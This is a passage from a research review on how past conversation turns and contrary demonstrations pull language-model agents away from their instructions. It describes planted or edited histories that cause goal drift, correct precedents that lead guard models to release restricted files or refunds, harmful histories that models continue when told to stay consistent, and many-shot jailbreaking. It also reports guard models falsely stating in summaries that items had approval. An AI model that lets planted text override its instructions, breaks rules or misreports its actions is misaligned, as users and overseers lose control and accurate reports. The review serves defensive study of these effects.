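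The inherited portfolio mattered in another version, in which the system prompt told the agent to cut emissions for a temporary period and then return to seeking profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the temporary period and ten further steps before a newer model took over. When the temporary period lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget. That is reasonable, but these agents had stopped making the kind of purchases that filled their history and failed only to reverse the earlier ones.

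Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. Each agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to call for low emissions instead, without telling the agent. To a model reading the conversation afterwards, the record would look like 15 steps of disobedience. In a further test with no history, the system prompt called for profit and a user message immediately after it called for low emissions.

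| Model | After taking over GPT-4o-mini's drifting run | After an edit reversed its own goal | When a user message contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept to the old goal | Followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT-5 family |
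| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Drifted further | Adopted the new goal | Followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Identified the goal but struggled to pursue it | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt more often than the version without reasoning |

How well a model obeyed the system prompt did not reliably predict how it handled a contrary history. Qwen3-235B did fairly well at putting the system prompt above the user but badly in both tests with a history, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the user but adopted the reversed goal immediately. This may be less surprising than Menon and colleagues suggest, because a user's message is an instruction with some authority and a record of past trades has none. A model could therefore treat the two differently without being inconsistent. However, the comparison covers only a handful of models.

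When the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held, GPT-5-mini recovered fully, though it had struggled to do so under a vaguer version. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. Some of the apparent influence of a bad history may therefore come from uncertainty about whether the instruction requires the agent to reverse its past actions.

The effect was also weaker in a second environment, where agents ordered a queue of emergency patients and the system prompt told them to put insured patients first. After taking over a drifting run there, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift notably. Menon and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Patients also leave the queue, so a past mistake leaves less to undo. The other models' recovery is more striking because many models would presumably prefer to treat the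 sickest patients first, in which case their own preference, as well as the history, went against the instruction.

A model may also notice that someone else wrote the history. Wang and colleagues, in their study of planted replies, gave models records of seriously harmful actions and then asked whether the earlier turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. It is hard to know how much of this was real recognition, since there were no comparable records that the model had written. Claude Opus 4.6 even disowned most of its own successful coding sessions. In a separate test on harmless preferences, models that were better at detecting planted text were hardly more likely to resist it. Recognition could still explain some of the resistance in takeover experiments, but not in the test with the edited goal, where each model continued its own work.

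### Mistakes and loops

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the content of a history from its length more cleanly. Their task needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves and varied the share that were wrong, keeping the number of turns fixed. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so length also had an effect. Larger models were also affected by past errors, but reasoning before each answer removed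 this effect.

These histories showed an assistant that was often wrong, but its errors followed no consistent rule that the model could adopt instead of the instruction. The result is therefore evidence that a poor record can make an agent's work worse even when it contains no competing rule.

In other tasks, the agent repeats particular moves. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call an agent's tendency to imitate its own earlier responses "conversational inertia". They placed an agent at the same point in a maze with a history of either four efficient moves (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). The position, goal and available moves were identical, so only the history could explain a difference in what the agent did next.

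Agents that started with the loop did much worse over the next 60 steps. Limiting the agent's view to its latest six rounds did not help, and it reached the goal in only 3.1% of episodes. The four planted moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the agent had presumably filled the history with similar moves of its own. Another method, which Wan and colleagues call clipping, lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest one. Clipping raised the success rate after the bad start to 32.8%. This result comes from a single starting point in one maze, but the comparison is unusually well controlled.

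They also compared these ways of limiting the history across eight kinds of task, including household chores, online shopping and puzzles. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Clipped history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

On average, all three models did worst when they had the most information about what they had already tried. But the history helped in some cases. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on household chores with the full history and 54.5 with a clipped one, and it also did better at shopping with the full history. Some chores require the agent to remember which places it has already searched. Clipping the history removes both bad examples and useful facts, so the difference in scores shows only which mattered more in a given task.

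Wan and colleagues also tried to train models out of the habit. They had a model choose an action twice in the same situation, once after reading a long history and once after reading a short one, then trained it to prefer the action it chose after the short history. No human had to mark which action was better. With clipping, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 59.2 to 59.8.

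### Correct decisions that set a bad precedent

The histories described so far contained mistakes, actions that no longer suited the goal, or nonsense. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. In the most extreme version, every action before the violation is correct.

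Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small "guard" models that run on a user's device and act as a final check on requests from a larger model in the cloud. When the larger model sends a request to delete a file or approve a refund, for example, the guard can carry it out, skip it or ask the user. In one session, the guard correctly deletes a file because the legal department has lifted the legal hold on it. Four items later, it deletes a file that is still under a hold.

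To measure how much the first decision contributes to the second, Tian and colleagues built pairs of ten-item queues that are identical except for the third item. In one queue, the third item is a look-alike, which has the same kind of restriction as the seventh item, except that someone with authority has lifted it. In the other, the third item is ordinary and has no restriction. The seventh item is always off limits. The effect of the precedent is

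Δ = Pr(violation | look-alike) − Pr(violation | ordinary item)

and a guard that judged every item on its own record would have Δ = 0. The safe rate is the percentage of sessions without a violation. It fell in all 13 open-weight models, eight of which appear here:

| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0 | 69.8 |
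| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 76.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 92.2 | 82.8 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 99.9 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0 | 99.7 |

The smallest drop was 0.3 points. These figures are biased toward large effects because they show each model at the sampling setting that produced its biggest drop. At a setting used for all the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B committed no violations with either queue. The large drops are much more reliable, and they recurred when Tian and colleagues repeated the test on new items.

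Small risks can add up if the cloud model resends a refused request. Over ten fresh sessions, the chance that Nemotron-3.5 released a given restricted item at least once was 18% without the look-alike in the queue and 75% with it.

### Copying the decision or misreading the item

A look-alike might cause violations simply because it introduces the idea that someone can lift a restriction. To test this, Tian and colleagues took sessions in which the guard had released the look-alike, changed the record to show the guard skipping it, and reran the model at the restricted item. They changed nothing else, so the notice lifting the first restriction stayed in place. The guard became more likely to skip the restricted item too. When they changed the record to show the guard asking the user, the guard usually became more likely to ask.

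To test whether the guard was just repeating its last action regardless of the item, the researchers made the same change to its decision on an ordinary item. This moved the rate of skipping only about a fifth as much, so the guard was mainly carrying over its decision from one item to a similar one. The degree of similarity also mattered. In a timesheet approval task, Nemotron-3.5 approved a restricted 63-hour timesheet in 5% of sessions with no precedent, 30% of sessions after correctly approving one for 48.5 hours, and every session after approving one for 66 hours.

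Labeling each item with its status, which showed the guard whether the restriction still applied, removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. This isn't much of a remedy, since a system that already has each item's status can block the action itself, but it helps locate the problem. Restating the general rule did less, which suggests that the guards misjudged whether the rule covered the current item more than they forgot the rule.

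The models' statements support this. When required to give a one-word verdict before acting, most of the models tested called the restricted item allowed in the sessions where they released it. In some closing summaries, models wrote that the item had been approved when only the look-alike had. One guard reported that two large refunds had a manager's approval when only one did. Measurements of internal activity in two Qwen models showed that they still registered the restricted item's marking after the precedent. The models apparently detected the restriction but concluded that someone had lifted it.

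If so, the precedent was consistent with the rule and the guards drew the wrong lesson from it, rather than choosing a demonstration over an instruction. The main experiment also falls short of a conflict trial because its prompts never state the rule. The guard has to infer from the item's record that, for instance, a file under a legal hold should stay.

Tian and colleagues did state a rule in a separate test based on customer service for a phone company: the agent was not allowed to lift a line's suspension after the contract's end date. Nemotron-3.5, this time reasoning before it acted, broke the rule in 5% of sessions after an unrelated permitted action and in 62% after it had correctly lifted another suspension. A written rule and step-by-step reasoning were evidently not enough to prevent the problem. The difference may be somewhat inflated, because an agent that merely tended to repeat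 its last type of action would also break the rule less often after the unrelated action, which was turning on roaming.

One look-alike precedent was enough to raise violations, and three more added almost nothing. The effect persisted when the look-alike was eight items back. Hard-coded chat replies, by contrast, usually had more influence as their number grew. The difference may be that the guard infers how the rule works from a single precedent, so further precedents only confirm it.

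### Training on pairs of decisions

Tian and colleagues removed most of the effect with a training method they call Paired Decision Distillation. They had Qwen3.8-27B, which was barely affected, work through queues that each contained a restricted item and a similar-looking item that could be released. They then trained eleven other models to reproduce its decisions at four points in each queue, changing only a small set of added weights.

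On new items from the same three kinds of task, all eleven trained models acted safely in nearly every session after a precedent. They also released the look-alikes at least as often as before, so they had not simply learned to refuse. The training carried over to two other kinds of task in most models, but in Nemotron-Cascade-2 it removed only about 9% of the effect there. All five kinds of task came from the same generator, so performance on real requests remains uncertain.

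Including the released look-alike in the training queues seems to be essential. Training without it lowered granite-4.2-8B's safe rate after a precedent from 81.8% to 42.1%, while the full method raised it to 100%. A written reminder to check each item's status was less dependable, removing most of the effect in one experiment but not in another. It also made the guards ask the user about ordinary items more often.

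### When the instruction endorses the history

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models short records of harmful conduct and had them choose what to do next. Under a neutral instruction, the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models almost always chose a safe action, but several models from other companies often continued the harm. When also told to stay consistent with past conduct, the leading models mostly continued the harm too. The same instruction had little effect when the record was harmless, so it took both the harmful record and the consistency instruction to change these models' behavior.

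Here the instruction had endorsed the demonstration, so a model that continued the harm was following both, and the instruction-following rate would count its choice as compliance. The model acted against its prior, in this case its trained reluctance to do harm, so this result does not show that demonstrations override instructions.

Within the Anthropic and OpenAI families, larger models changed more than smaller ones. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the ability to follow demonstrations grows with capability. Larger models could also have changed more because they followed the added instruction more closely or inferred more accurately what consistency required. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

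In ordinary work, agents are often instructed to follow what was done before. For example, an agent may receive a half-finished job with a note to continue in the same way. The coding agents that Xu and Wu tested switched from following documentation to following existing code after a single sentence gave the code precedence. What such an instruction requires depends on the record of earlier work, so whoever writes the record also decides what the agent is told to do, and the same instruction can be harmless or dangerous depending on the session.

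Rodríguez Salgado wrote the records by hand, turned reasoning off where possible and asked for only one decision per record. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model would keep going after seeing the results of its choice, or whether reasoning would lead it to question the instruction.

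## Why contrary demonstrations gain weight

Contrary demonstrations usually gain influence as they accumulate, and there are two main explanations. In the evidence account, each demonstration is information about what the user wants. After enough French replies, a model may infer that the user probably wants French, despite having asked for Russian. In the copying account, parts of the model make a word more probable if it followed similar text earlier in the prompt, which requires no inference about the user. For example, "EU" becomes likely after a run of replies that all read "EU".

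Both explanations could be true of the same model, but they predict different ways to weaken a demonstration's influence. If demonstrations work as evidence, they should stop affecting the output once the model is told that they reveal nothing about the author's wishes. If they work through copying, that information should make little difference, but varying the demonstrations' wording should weaken their effect.

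### Demonstrations as evidence

Suppose the author of a prompt wants either the behavior in the instruction (I) or the behavior in the demonstrations (D). Let L be the natural logarithm of the odds that the model gives to I after reading the instruction but before seeing any demonstrations:

L = log [P(I) / P(D)]

By Bayes' rule, a demonstration x multiplies those odds by P(x | I) / P(x | D), which compares how probable x is if the author wants I with how probable it is if the author wants D. For a contrary demonstration the ratio is below 1, so its logarithm is a negative number, −w. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, the logarithms add up, and after N of them the log-odds of I are

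L − wN

If the model follows the instruction with the same probability that it gives to I, the instruction-following rate is the logistic function of that quantity:

1 / (1 + e^−(L − wN))

The rate is 50% when L = wN, so the crossover comes at N = L/w. For example, if L = 4, the odds are about 55 to 1 in favor of the instruction, and if w = 0.5, each contrary demonstration is about 1.6 times as probable under D as under I. These values are not estimates for any real model.

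| Contrary demonstrations | Log-odds | Instruction-following rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 97% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | −4 | 2% |

The first four demonstrations lower the instruction-following rate by 10 percentage points and the next four lower it by 38, although all eight have the same weight. A sudden drop in the rate therefore doesn't require a sudden change in how the model works.

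Some real models seem to give contrary replies much more weight than this. In the fixed-phrase trials by Camassa and Shiller, OLMo 3.1 32B followed the instruction 85% of the time after one contrary reply and averaged 11% over the twelve turn counts. An L near 4 and a w slightly above 2 would produce both figures. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two results, so this fit indicates the scale of the effect but does not test the formula.

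These models always chose the most probable token, so under the formula, a model given a single prompt would switch abruptly from following the instruction to following the demonstrations once there were L/w of them. The gradual decline in the average would then come from differences in L and w among the questions and instructions.

### When each example adds less

Equal weights are doubtful in a conversation. The ninth French reply may have the same cause as the eighth, perhaps one early mistake, in which case it adds little information. A common adjustment replaces N with N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1:

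log-odds = L − wN^(1−α)

The crossover then moves to (L/w)^(1/(1−α)). With L = 4, w = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the rate falls to 88% after 16 demonstrations instead of 4, to 50% after 64 instead of 8, and to 2% after 256 instead of 16. Small differences in α can therefore greatly change how many demonstrations it takes to override an instruction.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a formula of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions with a personality the model would not normally adopt, such as a psychopathic one. They measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit that personality. In some runs they also used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to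 push it toward or away from the personality.

In their formula, steering changes the constant term (the counterpart of L) and examples change the other term. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for crossover points. Flipped labels on financial news gave similar results.

An instruction might also shift the constant term, but this experiment does not show that, because its examples opposed the model's trained habits rather than a written instruction. The formula also describes averages better than single prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

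In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a curve from Bayes' rule that has the constant-weight form, with w = K log(P⁺/P⁻). P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of an example under the demonstrated task and under the alternative, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. They compared this curve with a logistic curve and with two power laws from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts containing hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In the simpler power law, the examples' effect changes in proportion to a fixed power of their number.

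The Bayesian curve extrapolated best for small models trained on artificial data. When Arora and colleagues fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve's error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the simpler power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. But on seven real models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all the curves fitted about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning but does not prove it. A good fit also wouldn't rule out copying, which can strengthen with repetition in much the same way.

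These formulas also assume that L stays fixed as the prompt gets longer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* gives some reason to doubt this. In one test, a system prompt required the model to use French, and 78% of conversations stayed in French. Increasing the model's attention to that prompt raised the share to 84% with a weak boost and 91% with a stronger one. If an instruction loses influence as text accumulates, that loss accounts for some of the apparent weight of contrary demonstrations. The evidence is indirect, though, because extra attention to an instruction might improve compliance regardless of what had caused the failure.

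### Copying earlier text

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify induction heads by giving a model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. During the repeat, an induction head attends strongly to the token that followed the current one the first time. The sequence has no meaning, so the head can only be responding to the repetition.

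In the experiment where the user asks for "USA", every assistant turn opens with the same marker, followed by "EU". An induction head would therefore find "EU" after each earlier marker. French translations of different questions begin with different words, so the matches would support several tokens, each less strongly.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strong this kind of effect can be. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Even sequences of random words became highly probable after ten repetitions.

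Repeating only part of a sentence can also have this effect. Yan and colleagues repeated two tokens and randomized the rest each time. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second after the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance between them hardly mattered. French replies share some common words and phrases, so this weaker effect could favor French even when no two replies are identical.

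Models probably learn to copy during pretraining. Yan and colleagues found that in Wikipedia text, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. Copying earlier words therefore helps a model predict ordinary text. In that sense copying also uses evidence, but it is evidence about the next word, not about what the user wants.

### Internal summaries of a task

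A model needs some internal representation of the task to translate a new question into French, because copying words alone is not enough. One such representation is a function vector. Researchers compute it by averaging the output of each of a few attention heads while the model performs a task, such as naming a country's capital, and then adding the averages. Inserting this vector into the model's activity on another prompt can make it perform the same task without any examples.

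Yin and Steinhardt compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups overlapped little, and in seven models the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads were left intact.

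Models therefore seem to learn ordinary tasks from examples mainly through summaries of the task. But those tasks require a different answer for each input, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't work. As Camassa and Shiller suspect, induction heads could still dominate when every reply is "EU".

Instructions also produce function vectors, but largely through different heads. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) presented simple tasks to models both as written instructions and as examples, then selected the 20 heads that contributed most to each version. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters and four in the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion.

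Inserting both vectors generally improved accuracy more than inserting either one alone. This could mean they carry different information, although for some models inserting the same vector twice worked about as well. The heads for demonstrations had larger individual effects, while the effect of instructions was spread over more of the model.

A partial separation makes it easier to see how a model could register an instruction and still act on the demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show which the model would follow if they conflicted, because its instructions and examples always described the same task. The separation is also compatible with the evidence account, since separate heads could contribute to one judgment about what the author wants. Davidson and colleagues note that a common representation might exist in a form their method doesn't detect.

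### Two rules in one model

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* examines what happens inside a model when demonstrations contradict one another. In one task, the model has to infer which arithmetic operation the examples use when, for instance, one example fits multiplication and the rest fit addition. The study tested four Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

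A single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when seven correct examples surrounded the corrupted one. When the corrupted example made Qwen3-4B change a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer matched the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and could detect both rules in the early and middle layers. A clear prediction formed only in the late layers, where the correct and corrupted rules both gained probability. In the last layer, the correct rule had a probability of 39% and the corrupted one 22%, compared with 53% and 0% when every example was correct. Disabling a few of the attention heads involved raised performance by more than 10%, which is evidence that these heads helped cause the errors.

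This would not happen if the demonstrations had equal weights, because seven correct examples should easily outweigh one corrupted example. Position also mattered, as it did in Liu's experiment with identical labels. The order of independent examples makes no difference in the simple evidence formula, but here the damage depended on where the corrupted example was, which suggests that the model gives some positions too much weight.

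A single model can also alternate between inference and copying during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used lists of arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3. If the next problem is 68 − 60, a model that continues the sequence answers 4, while one that does the subtraction answers 8. On this test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

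The model's accuracy on standard tests stayed stable throughout, so it had not lost the ability to subtract. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which prevails. The models were base models with no instruction to follow, but similar competition might help explain why assistants of about the same ability respond so differently to contrary replies.

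### Checking the accounts against behavior

Copying better explains why most models abandon fixed phrases sooner than varied text. Under the evidence account, a demonstration's weight depends on how much more likely it is if it reflects what the user wants than if it is a mistake. The exact words of a French reply are about equally hard to predict in either case, so that difficulty cancels out, and what matters is how likely the assistant was to use French at all in each case. The account therefore gives no reason for "EU" to carry more weight than a French paragraph.

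The evidence account could still fit the result if L is lower for fixed phrases. Asking for "USA" in reply to every question is strange, so a model might be more likely to infer a mistake. But classifying questions is an ordinary request, and two of the three models tested on it did little better than they did with fixed phrases. Llama 3.3 70B is a problem for both accounts because it resisted fixed phrases better than varied text.

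Telling a model that its earlier replies were hard-coded tests the evidence account more directly. If the model treats this explanation as true, w should fall to zero and the log-odds should stay at L however many replies there are. The explanation increased compliance in most of the models tested, but several remained far from full compliance. Neither account easily explains this result by itself.

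Perhaps both processes contribute. If e is the weight of a contrary reply as evidence and c is its weight through copying, the log-odds are

L − (e + c)N

A convincing explanation would remove e and leave c. With illustrative values of L = 4, e = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the crossover would then move from 8 replies to about 13. An experiment that varies only the number of replies can estimate e + c but not e and c separately, so the shape of the curve alone is weak support for either account.

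*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether the influence of examples depends on what the model is told to do with them. The study placed harmful text in the prompt and measured how often the model then gave misaligned answers. When the text appeared as the assistant's earlier replies, the rate was 3.9%, but it rose to 52.3% when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same style. When the same kind of material was presented as documents, the request raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. Safe text had no such effect. If the model copied examples automatically, the harmful text should have had much more influence without the request. Because the request is itself an instruction, the result shows that wording can control the influence of examples, but not that the model inferred an unstated wish.

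Tian and colleagues found that one precedent can produce nearly all of the effect, which is hard to reconcile with a constant w. The formula with diminishing weight would need an α close to 1 to match this result. The evidence account fits more naturally if the guard generalizes from the first precedent, so that later ones add little.

Simple copying of the last action does not explain the results well either. In some models, correctly releasing an item under an exception to a different rule either raised violations less than half as much as releasing a look-alike did, or reduced them. Reusing a decision only when a new case looks similar is more selective than copying text but less careful than checking the evidence.

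The evidence from agents that repeat their own tool calls is mixed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models often repeat a call that has just failed. The wrong call was never the most probable next step before the failure, but afterwards it was in a large fraction of the test items. An error message is evidence against repeating the call, so copying is the more likely cause. The probability of the correct call also rose, presumably because it usually differed from the failed call by a single name or value, but it rose less than that of the failed call.

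*DeLoop* (2026) found the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B. The model chose a particular action in 73.7% of samples before carrying it out, but in only 4.9% immediately afterwards. When a note said that the action had been proposed but not run, the rate was 73.9%, so the model was responding to the action having been carried out, not just to its appearance in the text. The drop shrank as the history grew, and copying might become the stronger influence at that point. The two studies also had different starting points, which matters because an action that a model already favors has less room to become more probable than one it would not otherwise choose.

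Camassa and Shiller published two reasoning traces from Hermes 4 70B that closely resemble the two accounts. In the translation example, the model eventually decides that the user's instruction was the mistake and answers in French. In another trial, the model reads a series of "EU" replies, concludes that the user wants "USA" and plans to correct the mistake, but then outputs "EU".

In the second case, the model had apparently identified the right task but not acted on it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how this can happen in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. They recorded how a model's internal activity changed when a prompt contained one rule instead of another. Inserting that change into a run with the second rule restored the first rule's behavior 98% of the time on average, so the activity did carry the rule. But the rule determined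 the output only if its influence was strong enough at the tokens where the two answers diverged. For a reply as short as "EU", that may be the first token, where copying from earlier replies would also be strongest.

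## Model size, post-training and reasoning

Models differ widely in how many contrary demonstrations it takes before they stop following an instruction. The obvious possible explanations are size, post-training and step-by-step reasoning. The evidence on size is the hardest to interpret because people use it to answer several questions at once.

### Three claims about larger models

Larger models may learn more from examples and also follow instructions better. These could both be true without supporting the claim that larger models favor instructions over examples, or the reverse, when the two conflict.

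In the evidence formula, the crossover comes at L/w, the initial preference for the instruction divided by the weight of each contrary demonstration. Suppose a small model has L = 4 and w = 0.5, so its crossover comes at eight demonstrations. A larger model with L = 6 and w = 1 would follow an uncontradicted instruction more reliably (99.8% of the time instead of 98.2%) and learn more from each demonstration, but its crossover would come at six. If the larger model instead had L = 8 and w = 0.8, its crossover would come at ten. Whether size favors the instruction or the demonstrations therefore depends on whether L or w grows proportionally faster, which can't be determined by testing only instruction following or only learning from demonstrations.

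### Learning more from examples

The flipped-label experiments support the first claim fairly well. In the Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao tested, for instance, the influence of the examples more than tripled between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. But larger models are not more responsive to everything in a prompt.

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave base models unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", with a short piece of text in front. They measured how much this text raised the logit of a word it contained. A logit is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. When the text was the false statement "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost to "Munich" fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. When the text was an irrelevant word such as "Calculator", the boost to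 that word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Relative to a word whose score stayed the same, the irrelevant word became about 2.3 times as likely in the smallest model and 7.2 times as likely in the largest.

Both trends roughly follow a power law, in which the boost is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words, and a second family of models had exponents with the same signs. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting claims that conflict with stored knowledge, but that a random word contains no claim to reject. They did not examine the models' internal activity, so this is only one possible explanation. A stronger boost also doesn't mean that the model will output the random word, since a word like "calculator" is initially a very unlikely answer when the model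 is asked for the capital of Germany.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports a similar trend for beliefs expressed in the prompt. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to go along with these beliefs less often, whereas the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model went along with almost all of them. This is compatible with the flipped-label results, in which larger models gave up their priors more readily, because flipped labels show a consistent rule that the model can apply to a new case, while a false statement is only an assertion that a knowledgeable model has reason to doubt.

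### Following instructions better

In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina published the results of their tests on five Qwen3.5 models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The table gives the percentage of items on which each model kept to its usual answer when told to give a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number, counting only items that it could answer correctly under an ordinary instruction:

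| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96 | 94 | 98 | 61 |
| 2 billion | 98 | 84 | 94 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 81 | 37 | 33 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 25 | 50 | 57 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 4 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

In the first three tasks, the smallest models almost always ignored the unusual instruction and the largest almost always followed it. Since the models come from one family and share a training recipe, size is a more plausible explanation for this difference than it would be in a comparison across companies.

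The improvement was not steady, though. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one on both sentiment tasks. Farajidizaji and Raina tried three wordings of each instruction, and for financial news the 9-billion model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across them. At that size, the wording could matter more than doubling the parameters. The smallest model's arithmetic figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only about 16 problems, the 8.7% of 180 that the model solved under the ordinary instruction.

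The format may have made the small models seem worse at following instructions than they were. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, the researchers read the answer from the model's first token, so the model had to find the correct answer and switch away from it in a single step. A small model might recognize the request but be unable to do both at once. None of the prompts contained demonstrations, so these results support the second claim but don't test the third.

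*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of instructions that go against habits from training, with 506 questions each in English and Chinese. For example, models had to make deliberate spelling mistakes or give ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, Qwen3 without reasoning scored 30.4% at 30 billion parameters and 40.3% at 235 billion. The larger version ranked fifth among the tested models on IFEval, an established test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. A high score on ordinary instructions is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles instructions that go against its training.

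### Breaking a repeated pattern

The best-known evidence for the third claim comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks, one of which sets an instruction against a pattern. A typical prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly, and then supplies the first five: A, B, A, B, A. Following the instruction would produce another A, but continuing the pattern would produce B. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two letters, so guessing would score 50%.

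Most of the larger models scored zero. The exceptions were GPT-4, an early fine-tuned version of GPT-4, and GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated outputs. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the smallest models did slightly better because they were worse at picking up the pattern.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the prize tasks on Google's PaLM, including a version almost twice as large as any model in the original contest. These are the percentages of correct answers on the pattern-breaking task:

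| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and pattern only | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| With a solved example picked at random | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| With one fixed solved example | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| With the fixed example and its reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |

The task in the first row is weak evidence that larger models shift toward patterns, because models of every size mostly followed the pattern. The rate of following the instruction fell only from 4.8% to almost zero as size increased.

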